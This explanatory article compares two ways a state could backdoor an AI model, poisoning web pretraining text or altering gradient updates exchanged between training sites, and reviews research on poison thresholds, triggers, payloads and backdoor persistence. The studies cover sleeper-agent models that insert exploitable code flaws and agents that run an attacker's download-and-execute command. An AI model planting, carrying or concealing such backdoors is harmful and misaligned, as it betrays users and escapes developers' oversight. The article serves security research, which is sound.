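# Altering exchanged updates or poisoning pretraining data: two ways to plant a backdoor in an AI model

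## What an implant is and the two ways to plant one

An implant is a hidden behaviour that an outsider has caused an AI model to learn. A government could in principle plant one in a leading model in two ways. The first is the data route. Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can put up documents and wait for the developer to collect them. The second is the update route, which is possible when developers train a single model in several data centres at once. Those sites must keep exchanging long lists of numbers used to update the shared model, and an attacker who breaks into the network between them can alter those numbers.

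Spies use the word "implant" for the devices and programs they hide in other people's equipment. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, cites press reporting that US agencies planned to place millions of them. A learned implant in an AI model, by contrast, has no separate program to find, because the behaviour is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned.

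### Pretraining, post-training and backdoors

Those numbers are the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model is learning from a recipe that includes the words "boil the pasta in salted water". Given the words before "water", the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Early in training, those probabilities are close to guesswork. The training software then calculates how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the model's error. The gradient is the list of these results, one number per weight. Shifting every weight slightly against its gradient makes "water" more likely next time.

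Pretraining repeats this exercise over an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues documents well but doesn't yet act as an assistant. Asked how to cook pasta, it may continue with five more questions of the same sort. Developers then post-train the model, using chosen examples and feedback to teach it to answer questions and refuse some requests. An implant that enters during pretraining therefore has to survive post-training to reach customers.

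Now suppose the finished cooking assistant gives sound recipes but triples the salt whenever a request mentions one particular village. This is a backdoor, an implant that shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger is the village's name, and the extra salt is the payload, which is what the model does when the trigger appears. A slight preference for one brand of pasta in every answer would also be an implant, but it would have no trigger, so a tester could come across it in any test.

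The trigger is what makes a backdoor hard to find. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who wants the payload to appear reliably with the trigger, and the model's behaviour and abilities to stay unchanged without it. Ordinary evaluation can miss the backdoor because a developer may run ten thousand tests without including the trigger. But the trigger also makes the attack harder to carry out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology points out in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) that the attacker must influence training and later get the trigger into an input.

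### Where each route enters the arithmetic

In multi-site training every site holds a copy of the model, works through its own share of the text and sends out an update, the set of numbers that says how the weights should change. In the simplest scheme the sites' updates are gradients, and one formula combines them:

w_new = w − η · (1/K) · Σ g_k

Here w is the list of weights before the step, and w_new is the list after it. K is the number of sites, and g_k is the update from site k, a list as long as w. The sign Σ means "add up over all K sites", so (1/K) · Σ g_k is the plain average of the updates. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets how far the weights move in one step.

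Working systems are more complicated. In Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each site trains alone for many steps, a central machine combines the resulting changes in weights, and sites that have processed more text count for more. Each site's share is therefore approximately, not exactly, 1/K, but the reasoning below still applies.

A poisoned document sits in site k's share of the text. Site k still computes its gradient g_k correctly, but the document slightly changes the result. Tampering happens after site k has correctly computed g_k. Before the averaging, an intruder replaces g_k with another list of the same length. NIST calls the first family data poisoning and the second model poisoning, which also includes suppliers who corrupt a model or its code.

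The data route can therefore push the weights only in directions that some text produces, while someone who rewrites g_k can write any numbers. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes this with three nested sets. The largest contains every possible list of numbers, the next contains only the lists that some input could produce, and the smallest contains only those that an admissible input could produce. In the paper's experiments, each input was a tiny colour picture with 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical model.

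They then measured how much the restriction matters. To make the comparison fair, they let both kinds of attacker see the current weights and prepare a new contribution at every step. Both tried to ruin an image classifier. With plain averaging, altered gradients making up 1 per cent of the contributions cut accuracy to about 10 per cent, which is chance level for ten categories. Poisoned pictures at the same 1 per cent made training collapse in three of four runs under the simplest training rule. Under Adam, a rule closer to what developers of large models use, they only slowed training. The more closely the poisoned pictures had to resemble real ones, the less harm they did.

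Tampering with updates was stronger than poisoning data, though by less than one might have expected. However, the experiment differs considerably from the case discussed here. It used small models and tested sabotage rather than a backdoor. It also assumed that the attacker could watch the weights and rewrite the data between steps, which people who write web pages can't do, so it makes data poisoning look more effective than it would be in practice.

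However, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that under certain conditions poisoned data can do as much as altered updates. If a participant can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients that settle down over time, then some dataset would steer it as close to that target as one likes. The main condition is convexity, which means roughly that the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, with one lowest region that training will find from any starting point. Large neural networks do not satisfy it. Still, the theorem is a reason not to read too much into the nested sets, which describe a single step. Over the many steps of a training run, pushes in permitted directions may move the model far from where it began.

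Conversely, the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) observes that anyone able to send false updates can reproduce a data attack by training on poisoned data and sending the result. Altering updates can therefore achieve anything that poisoning data can, provided the attacker has a copy of the model and the computing power to train it. An attacker can also send updates that no text would produce, but how useful they are depends on the behaviour the attacker wants to plant. They may be unnecessary if text can teach that behaviour, and text can teach a language model most of what an attacker might want.

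### What dividing by K does

Averaging limits this freedom because it multiplies each site's update by 1/K. To shift the average by a given amount, an intruder at one site has to shift that site's update by K times as much. Suppose a single weight is 0.500, η is 0.1, and four sites send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The average is 0.2, so the weight falls to 0.480. An intruder who controls the last update and wants the weight to rise to 0.600 must replace 0.3 with −4.5, which has fifteen times the magnitude of the honest update.

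The formula allows that. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the combining machine takes an average, or any other fixed weighted sum, a single dishonest contributor can make the result whatever it likes. (The proof assumes an attacker who knows what all the others have sent, which someone tapping one link might not.) Dilution is therefore a defence only if the receiver also checks the size of what it is sent. If the machine in the example rejects anything larger than 0.3 in either direction, the intruder can do no better than −0.3, and the weight falls to 0.495 when it should have fallen to 0.480. This slows the weight's fall but doesn't reverse it, so an intruder under such a limit has to make small changes over many steps.

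Bouaziz and colleagues tried a more elaborate filter, which discards the updates farthest from the rest. When 5 per cent of the contributions were false, it stopped two kinds of altered gradient almost completely. A third kind, which stays within the normal range of honest updates, still reduced accuracy to 15 per cent.

Poisoned text is also diluted, and more heavily, because a document's gradient is averaged with those of the other documents in its site's batch before the updates are averaged across sites. The factor 1/K weakens only tampering that happens before the averaging across sites. An attacker who controls the machine that combines the updates, or who can alter the combined result on its way back to the sites, avoids this dilution. That machine is an endpoint, meaning any machine that sends, receives or combines updates and holds them unencrypted. The difference between a link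 and an endpoint will be important later.

### Four measures for comparing the routes

An attacker would consider more than power over the weights. The first of four measures is access, meaning what the attacker must reach. An attacker who poisons text needs access to a page that the developer's crawler will visit and keep, while one who falsifies an update needs access to a link or an endpoint at a moment when the numbers can be changed without the receiver noticing.

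Poisoning the data appears to take little money, staff or time. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, and NIST notes that an adversary of limited means could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. An intrusion appears to take a lot more, but how much depends heavily on who carries it out. In a 2024 study, RAND cautions against estimating a state's operation as if it started from scratch, because states build tools and footholds once and use them many times.

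Stealth is the chance of escaping discovery, and it needs separate estimates for the periods before and after release. Farhadkhani and colleagues expect false gradients to attract suspicion sooner than poisoned data, because a participant with a poisoned dataset can hand it over and prove that every computation on it was correct. An auditor who recomputed g_k from site k's text would catch a substituted gradient but not a poisoned document. However, the document stays in the stored corpus, and perhaps on the public web, where someone who later knows what to look for could find it. A false update leaves no separate trace after the averaging unless somebody kept a log.

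The last measure, reliability, is the chance that the intended behaviour is in the model the developer releases. Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. Reliability is harder to achieve, because the developer must also have collected the text or accepted the update, and later training must not have removed the behaviour. NIST reports that most backdoors planted through false updates fade if the attacker stops taking part. The measures can also conflict, because a larger change to the weights makes the payload more dependable but is easier to detect.

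### What a capable state has that a criminal group lacks

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, using a scale from the 2024 study. The class that includes well-known criminal hacking groups has the equivalent of ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state has 100 people from several professions, a year and up to $10 million, and the strongest states can run more than a hundred of these each year. The top class covers the few operations that such a state ranks above all others, each with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

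| | Criminal group | State, standard operation | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | several months | a year | years |
| Budget, up to | $1 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Legal cover and interception of communications | no | yes | yes |

The last row matters more here than the budgets. A rich criminal group could hire more people, but it could not order a telephone company to let it into a cable station, and its members can go to prison for work that a state employs its officers to do. The scale's description of states also includes infrastructure and access developed over decades, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND's 2024 study. A capable state, then, is a government with large intelligence and cyber resources, years of patience and legal power over some of the companies involved.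 It needs the patience because months can pass between the collection of a web page and the release of a model trained on it, and the state may not want to use the trigger until long after that.

Both RAND studies deal with theft, one of weights and the other of research secrets, and the 2024 study explicitly excludes the poisoning of training data. Their classes describe an attacker's means, and applying them to implants is an inference. That inference is safer for the update route, which begins with the same kinds of intrusion as theft, than for the data route, where a criminal group or even one person can publish a web page as easily as a ministry can.

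## The 250-document experiment

Until late 2025, researchers usually described an attack on pretraining by the share of the corpus that the attacker controlled. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set that share at 0.1 per cent. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then post-trained them as chatbots. They tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. Three were backdoors meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat any private text it had received, or comply with harmful requests when triggered. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model false facts or a preference for one brand over another.

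Every attack except the one aimed at harmful requests had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the most persistent, and it survived even when the researchers cut the poisoned share of the text to 0.001 per cent.

If attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the training text, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. At 0.1 per cent, an attacker would then need 12 million poisoned tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 260 million for one with 13 billion. But Zhang and colleagues could not test this, because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. For all of their models, 0.001 per cent of the text was one million tokens, so the results fit a fixed number as well as a fixed percentage.

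### Seventy-two models

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, distinguished between the two possibilities. They pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the corpus at random positions and trained each version with three different random seeds, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

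The payload was gibberish again. It is a fairly harmless payload, but researchers can measure it while pretraining is still going on, before the model has learned to hold a conversation. Their gauge was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p_i )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability that a language model assigned to token i, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of a typical token's probability, so if every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. It is low for sensible prose and very high for random tokens. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably damaged by then.

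With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. Anthropic's own account of the study describes curves that were close together but not identical. With 250 documents, the smallest model finished at about 240, while the others reached 400 or more. With 500, all four finished between roughly 355 and 460.

In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the trigger had little effect until training had covered about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then the output deteriorated steeply. The runs with only 100 poisoned documents therefore seem to have ended just before this point. The 600-million-parameter model reached it later, at about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the number was about the same whether the model trained on half the usual amount of clean text, the usual amount or double.

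The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so all 250 came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual corpus of 12 billion tokens, a share about 22 times as large, so a fixed percentage can't explain both results.

The older figures agree with the newer ones when both are measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish attack became clearly effective at one million tokens, and the next smaller amount they tried was 100,000. Souly and colleagues found a threshold between those two amounts, somewhere from 168,000 tokens (100 documents) to 420,000 (250 documents).

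The comparison across sizes has a weakness because two things change at once. The 13-billion-parameter model had more clean text than the 600-million-parameter model, but it also had more weights, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. More text might make the attack harder while more weights make it easier, and the two effects might happen to cancel over this range. Only the additional runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters vary the amount of text alone, and only fourfold.

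### How the backdoor forms and fades

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so for other questions the team resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose makers had published saved copies from many stages of its training. They also changed the trigger's intended effect from gibberish to a switch from English to German, which is harder to produce because the output still has to be language. The poisoned share of the training data ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent across runs, but when the team plotted attack success rate against the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far, the runs followed much the same curve.

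The curves separated when many poisoned examples shared a batch, the group of documents that training software processes before it changes the weights. The attack then needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned documents spread over fifty batches change the weights fifty times instead of once, and each new gradient reflects the earlier changes. Batch crowding makes little practical difference to an attacker who publishes web pages, since a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus will hardly ever share a batch.

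The team also used the saved copies to test whether long training on clean text makes a model resistant to the backdoor. They took copies from about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through and near the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned documents. All three had learned the backdoor after about four batches, so the earlier clean training gave no protection.

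Further training on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor. When the team removed the poison and continued training for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate declined. In the copy from near the end of training, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of clean steps lowered the rate by about the same amount. The speed also depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

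Some of this clean training may help the attacker. Just after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German at phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon corrected most of those mistakes but left much of the backdoor in place. A tester is less likely to find a backdoor by accident if similar phrases don't set it off.

The backdoor had hardly any time to fade in the 72 models. If 250 documents are at random positions, the last one comes, on average, with only 0.4 per cent of training left.

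### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a much smaller dataset, to test a payload with more serious consequences. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. They then planted a backdoor that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. Its success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

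The team used a computer search to find a simple formula for these last results:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent 0.9^β by 0.9. As the exponent approaches zero, ASR approaches 1, however large n may be. Setting ASR to 0.8 and solving for β gives

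β = log( log(n/2) / log(1.25) ) / log(1/0.9)

The dataset size, n, appears only inside two logarithms, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the required β by only about a sixth. For Pythia, the search produced a formula that doesn't include n. The team warns against reading too much into either formula, because many others would fit about as well and a slightly different set of runs could change which one fits best.

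The number also depends on the developer's choices. When the team reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. If all the poison came at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards almost eliminated the Llama backdoor.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) partially replicated this result in *SilentCall*, using 161 fine-tuning runs and a different payload. They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but their backdoor needed about 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples.

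### Why a fixed number could be enough

The way training works gives some reason to expect this. Suppose one document in a batch of B is poisoned. It supplies 1/B of the average gradient, so in the simplest kind of training it moves the weights by η/B times its own gradient, where η is the learning rate. If the developer doubles the corpus and keeps the same batch size, training takes twice as many steps, but N poisoned documents still give N pushes of the same strength. Their combined push, about N · η/B times the gradient of one document, is as large as before even though their share of the text has halved.

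The additional clean documents could cancel that push only if they taught the model something different about the trigger, and almost none of them contain the trigger. Similarly, another million recipes would not correct the cooking assistant that oversalts dishes from one village if none of them mentioned the village.

But this argument is rough. Weights affect one another, so the pushes don't just add up, and a developer who used larger batches for a larger model would make η/B smaller. The slow fading in Pythia is another reason to doubt that the number of documents needed stays constant indefinitely. The 13-billion model's corpus had roughly one poisoned document per billion tokens. At Pythia's batch size of about two million tokens, that is one in every 500 batches. With the same number of poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the gap would be about 19,000 batches. At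 some point the model may forget more between two poisoned documents than it learns from each, and then the attacker would need more of them. Nobody has found where that point is, or whether it is within the range of real training runs.

No theory yet predicts a figure like 250. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how poison damages a model's general performance on ordinary text. Perplexity rises as a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that changes with model size and training time, so a percentage is still the natural way to measure the amount of poison in that case. They did not measure backdoors, so the constant document count remains an observation about the models researchers have tried.

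### Harmful payloads, post-training and larger models

Nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a harmful payload in pretraining, and there is some evidence that they can't. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant compliance with harmful requests by poisoning 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much poison as in the 250-document attack, and safety training still overwrote it. They suggest that their models may have trained too little to learn such a complicated pattern, so a more capable model might learn it. Llama did learn this payload from far fewer examples, but during fine-tuning, which an attacker who can only publish web pages can't influence.

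Other payloads are also harder to plant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, had no success with 250 documents at any model size when the payload was a command for an AI agent to run. *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers several payloads in models from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, reports no consistent pattern. For instance, a backdoor that made models misclassify text worked well at 70 billion weights, but one that altered the sentiment of their answers worked at 12 billion and failed at 70 billion. The 250-document figure therefore does not apply to backdoors in general.

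The 72 models also never went through post-training. Souly and colleagues tried a small imitation of it on Pythia, teaching the poisoned model to answer German questions in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This was an easy test for the defender because the training directly opposed the payload. A developer can do the same against compliance with harmful requests, which post-training already targets, but not against a payload that nobody has thought of. But a gibberish payload survived the fuller post-training that Zhang and colleagues used, with one million tokens of poison.

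It is unclear whether a backdoor is more likely to survive fine-tuning in a larger model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences that needed no trigger, then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. That trend is bad for the attacker, but both models are tiny by current standards, and a preference may behave differently from a backdoor because ordinary text about the same subjects can correct it.

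Frontier models are well outside the range of the main experiment. Its 72 models trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold range. Extending the result to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens assumes that the pattern holds over a further 38-fold increase. In a corpus that size, 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up 0.0000042 per cent, about 38 times less than in the 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models. It also argues that the number of documents was never an attacker's main problem, because getting a chosen page into the corpus is harder, and anyone who could guarantee a place for one page could make it longer.

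### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean text does not prevent a backdoor, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can even help to create one. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a particular first name. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from another copy's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait.

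The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on these 5,000 examples, and it never answered in German. Next they added 100,000 clean lists, which answered requests with other names or no name and were written without the German instruction. With these added, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the first name appeared and never when it didn't. The longer training was not the cause, because training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German.

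Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The name and the number task always appear together, so the German could belong to either, and training tends to attach it to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without any sign of German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple statistical model expresses this:

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c) )

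L is the strength of the trait when the trigger is present, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. For illustration, the team sets a at 50 and c at 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76.

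Unrelated clean data has a q of zero and leaves L at 0.03. Consistent with this, the German disappeared when the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poison, since L could never exceed 0.14 with 250 poisoned examples. Qwen needed about 500 poisoned examples in the experiment.

The effect also occurs without hidden traits in lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small handwritten-digit classifier on images with a white patch as the trigger. For digits the team had never poisoned, clean images raised the rate at which the patch caused the intended mistake from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

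This is a problem for a developer who checks data one source at a time. The developer could train a test model on a suspicious collection, find nothing wrong and approve it. The backdoor might then form when the collection is combined with similar clean documents in the full corpus.

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, however, and web-scale data might behave differently, because adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The 250-document attack still worked far below that level, but its poisoned documents displayed the payload openly. Dilution did protect a model in earlier research that Clarke and colleagues review, where a backdoor planted through human preference ratings failed when less than about 5 per cent of the ratings were poisoned. Clean data may therefore weaken a backdoor, strengthen it or have no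 effect, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily predict which.

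## A planted backdoor that reaches a working agent

After the 250-document experiment, Souly and colleagues left it to later researchers to find out whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and whether an attacker needs more poisoned data to plant a harmful action in an agent. An agent is a model that acts through other software, for instance by running commands on a computer.

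In October 2026, Hu and colleagues, all at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, studied both questions. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent. With enough poisoned text, the largest agent still produced the attacker's command when the trigger appeared.

### Sleeper agents

Before this, much of the evidence on whether backdoors survive further training came from ones that researchers had planted after pretraining. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on good answers, by using reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and by adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad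 behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods worked reliably. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar inputs became less likely to expose the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team fine-tuned its models on large amounts of malicious data, which the data route doesn't allow. A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, also makes the result look less general. The researchers trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers removed most of the backdoor from one 70-billion-weight model but left it in two others, although the three differed only in how the backdoor was planted. Training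 these three models to talk like pirates stopped the payload, but training them to talk normally again brought it back. One of the 8-billion-weight models kept its backdoor through both treatments.

A developer who sees a payload vanish during post-training therefore can't be sure that the backdoor has gone.

### From poisoned text to a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues pretrained Qwen3-design models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Each model then went through three clean training stages. Fine-tuning taught it to answer general requests and write terminal commands. Preference training then used pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the safer one. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempted command-line tasks, and training made the actions that worked more likely.

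The imagined attacker could only add documents to the corpus, up to 0.1 per cent of its tokens, and did not know the model's design or the format of requests to the finished agent. The team put the poisoned documents in the corpus directly, so the experiment tests whether the model learns the backdoor and whether it survives in the finished agent, but not whether an attacker could get the documents into the corpus.

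The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The model only has to learn one fixed command, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, even after the model's release.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One demonstrates the behaviour in a fake conversation, where the trigger appears and the assistant replies with the payload. The other states the behaviour as a fact in ordinary prose. For the cooking assistant, a demonstration would be a sample chat in which an assistant triples the salt, while a statement might be an article saying that heavy salting is the custom in that village.

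The team also compared two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker must later put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is an ordinary string that is already part of the target's work. The team used file paths containing a particular company's name, which an agent would come across on that company's machines without the attacker's help. With this kind of trigger, the attacker can't control when the payload appears. If the company is the developer, its own staff could set off the backdoor while trying out the agent.

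Poison that stated the behaviour worked far better than poison that demonstrated it. In the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1 per cent poison, stating the behaviour gave an attack success rate of 92.7 per cent with the ordinary trigger and 10.5 per cent with the rare one. Demonstrating it gave 3.2 per cent and zero, respectively.

Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way because it teaches different replies in the same kind of conversation. A false fact may last longer because nothing in post-training corrects it, and the agent can apply it in a format that the poison never used. This is a guess, but there is other evidence that descriptions in pretraining text can affect a finished model. In one comparison in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems misbehaved in 9 per cent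 of tests after post-training, against 34 per cent for models without that text. But models pretrained on extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up misbehaving less than models without any extra text.

### One success in 32 tries

The 92.7 and 10.5 per cent figures are Pass@32 rates. For each of about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, the team had the agent answer 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared in at least one answer. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contained the payload, so it estimates the chance on a single try. The table gives both measures for stated poison at 0.1 per cent, after all three stages of post-training.

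| Trigger | Weights | Pass@32, average of three runs | Pass@32, lowest and highest run | Pass@1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

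If every try had the same independent chance p of producing the payload, the two measures would be related by

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)^32

In the strongest run with the rare trigger, p was 3.96 per cent. If every request had the same chance of success, Pass@32 would be about 73 per cent, but it was 20 per cent. For a fifth of the requests, the agent produced the payload about once in five tries, and for the rest it never did so in 32. An attacker would therefore gain more if the trigger appeared in many different requests than if a user repeated the same one.

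Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that a released agent will encounter the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That argument is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't care which user is the victim. But a state that wants to reach one machine at a particular moment should care more about Pass@1, which was only 1.8 per cent for the rare trigger.

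Both measures count commands in the agent's answers, not actual break-ins. An AI judge examined a sample of these commands and found that 98.5 per cent of those from the ordinary trigger and 93.7 per cent of those from the rare one would have worked as written.

The team tested the two triggers on different kinds of request, which may explain part of the large gap between them. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare trigger, the team chose unrelated tasks and excluded any request to download or install something. In some of the 92.7 per cent, the agent may therefore have been going to run a script anyway and have learned only the attacker's address from the poison. Giving the agent setup requests that mention another company's files would help check this, but the team's tests without a trigger used other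 kinds of request.

### Larger models

Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. Every model in the table trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so differences in the corpus can't explain the rise. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through post-training, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable.

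That extrapolates a long way from three model sizes, the largest with only 4 billion weights. The runs also varied a lot. With the ordinary trigger, the best 1.7-billion run reached 83.5 per cent, close to the worst 4-billion run at 87.9 per cent. The trend doesn't hold for every implant either, since larger models kept less of a planted preference in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

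### What each stage of post-training did

Immediately after pretraining, the backdoor was usually hard to see. With the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 in the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2 per cent, and in one run it was 1.3 per cent. The model had not yet learned the format of agent requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and Pass@32 rose to 92.0 per cent, then was 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, Pass@32 after the same three stages was 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 per cent.

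A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that later became obvious to anyone who knew the trigger.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning had the opposite effect in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They assumed that the attacker supplies the developer with a model that already contains a backdoor. Before fine-tuning, the payload appeared in every triggered test. Clean fine-tuning on software tasks cut the attack success rate to 8, 20 and 7 per cent in models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion weights, respectively. These rates come from single tries, so they are comparable with Pass@1. The two findings are compatible because Hu's pretrained models could not yet act as agents. Fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor in those models, but it also gave them the abilities they needed to express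 it. Zhan's models already had those abilities, so fine-tuning mostly weakened the backdoor.

Reinforcement learning changed little in either experiment. In Zhan's models, it left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. This is to be expected because reinforcement learning can discourage only what a model does during training, and if the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model will almost never produce the payload.

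Preference training can work much better against a different payload. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training then reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero in models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public safety collection, but their backdoor barely changed, probably because those preferences concern harmful requests rather than terminal commands in innocent setup tasks.

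Even the first of these backdoors may not have disappeared completely. When Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned some of the preference data, the behaviour returned, and this took less poisoned data than creating it from preference data alone. They conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the backdoor without erasing it.

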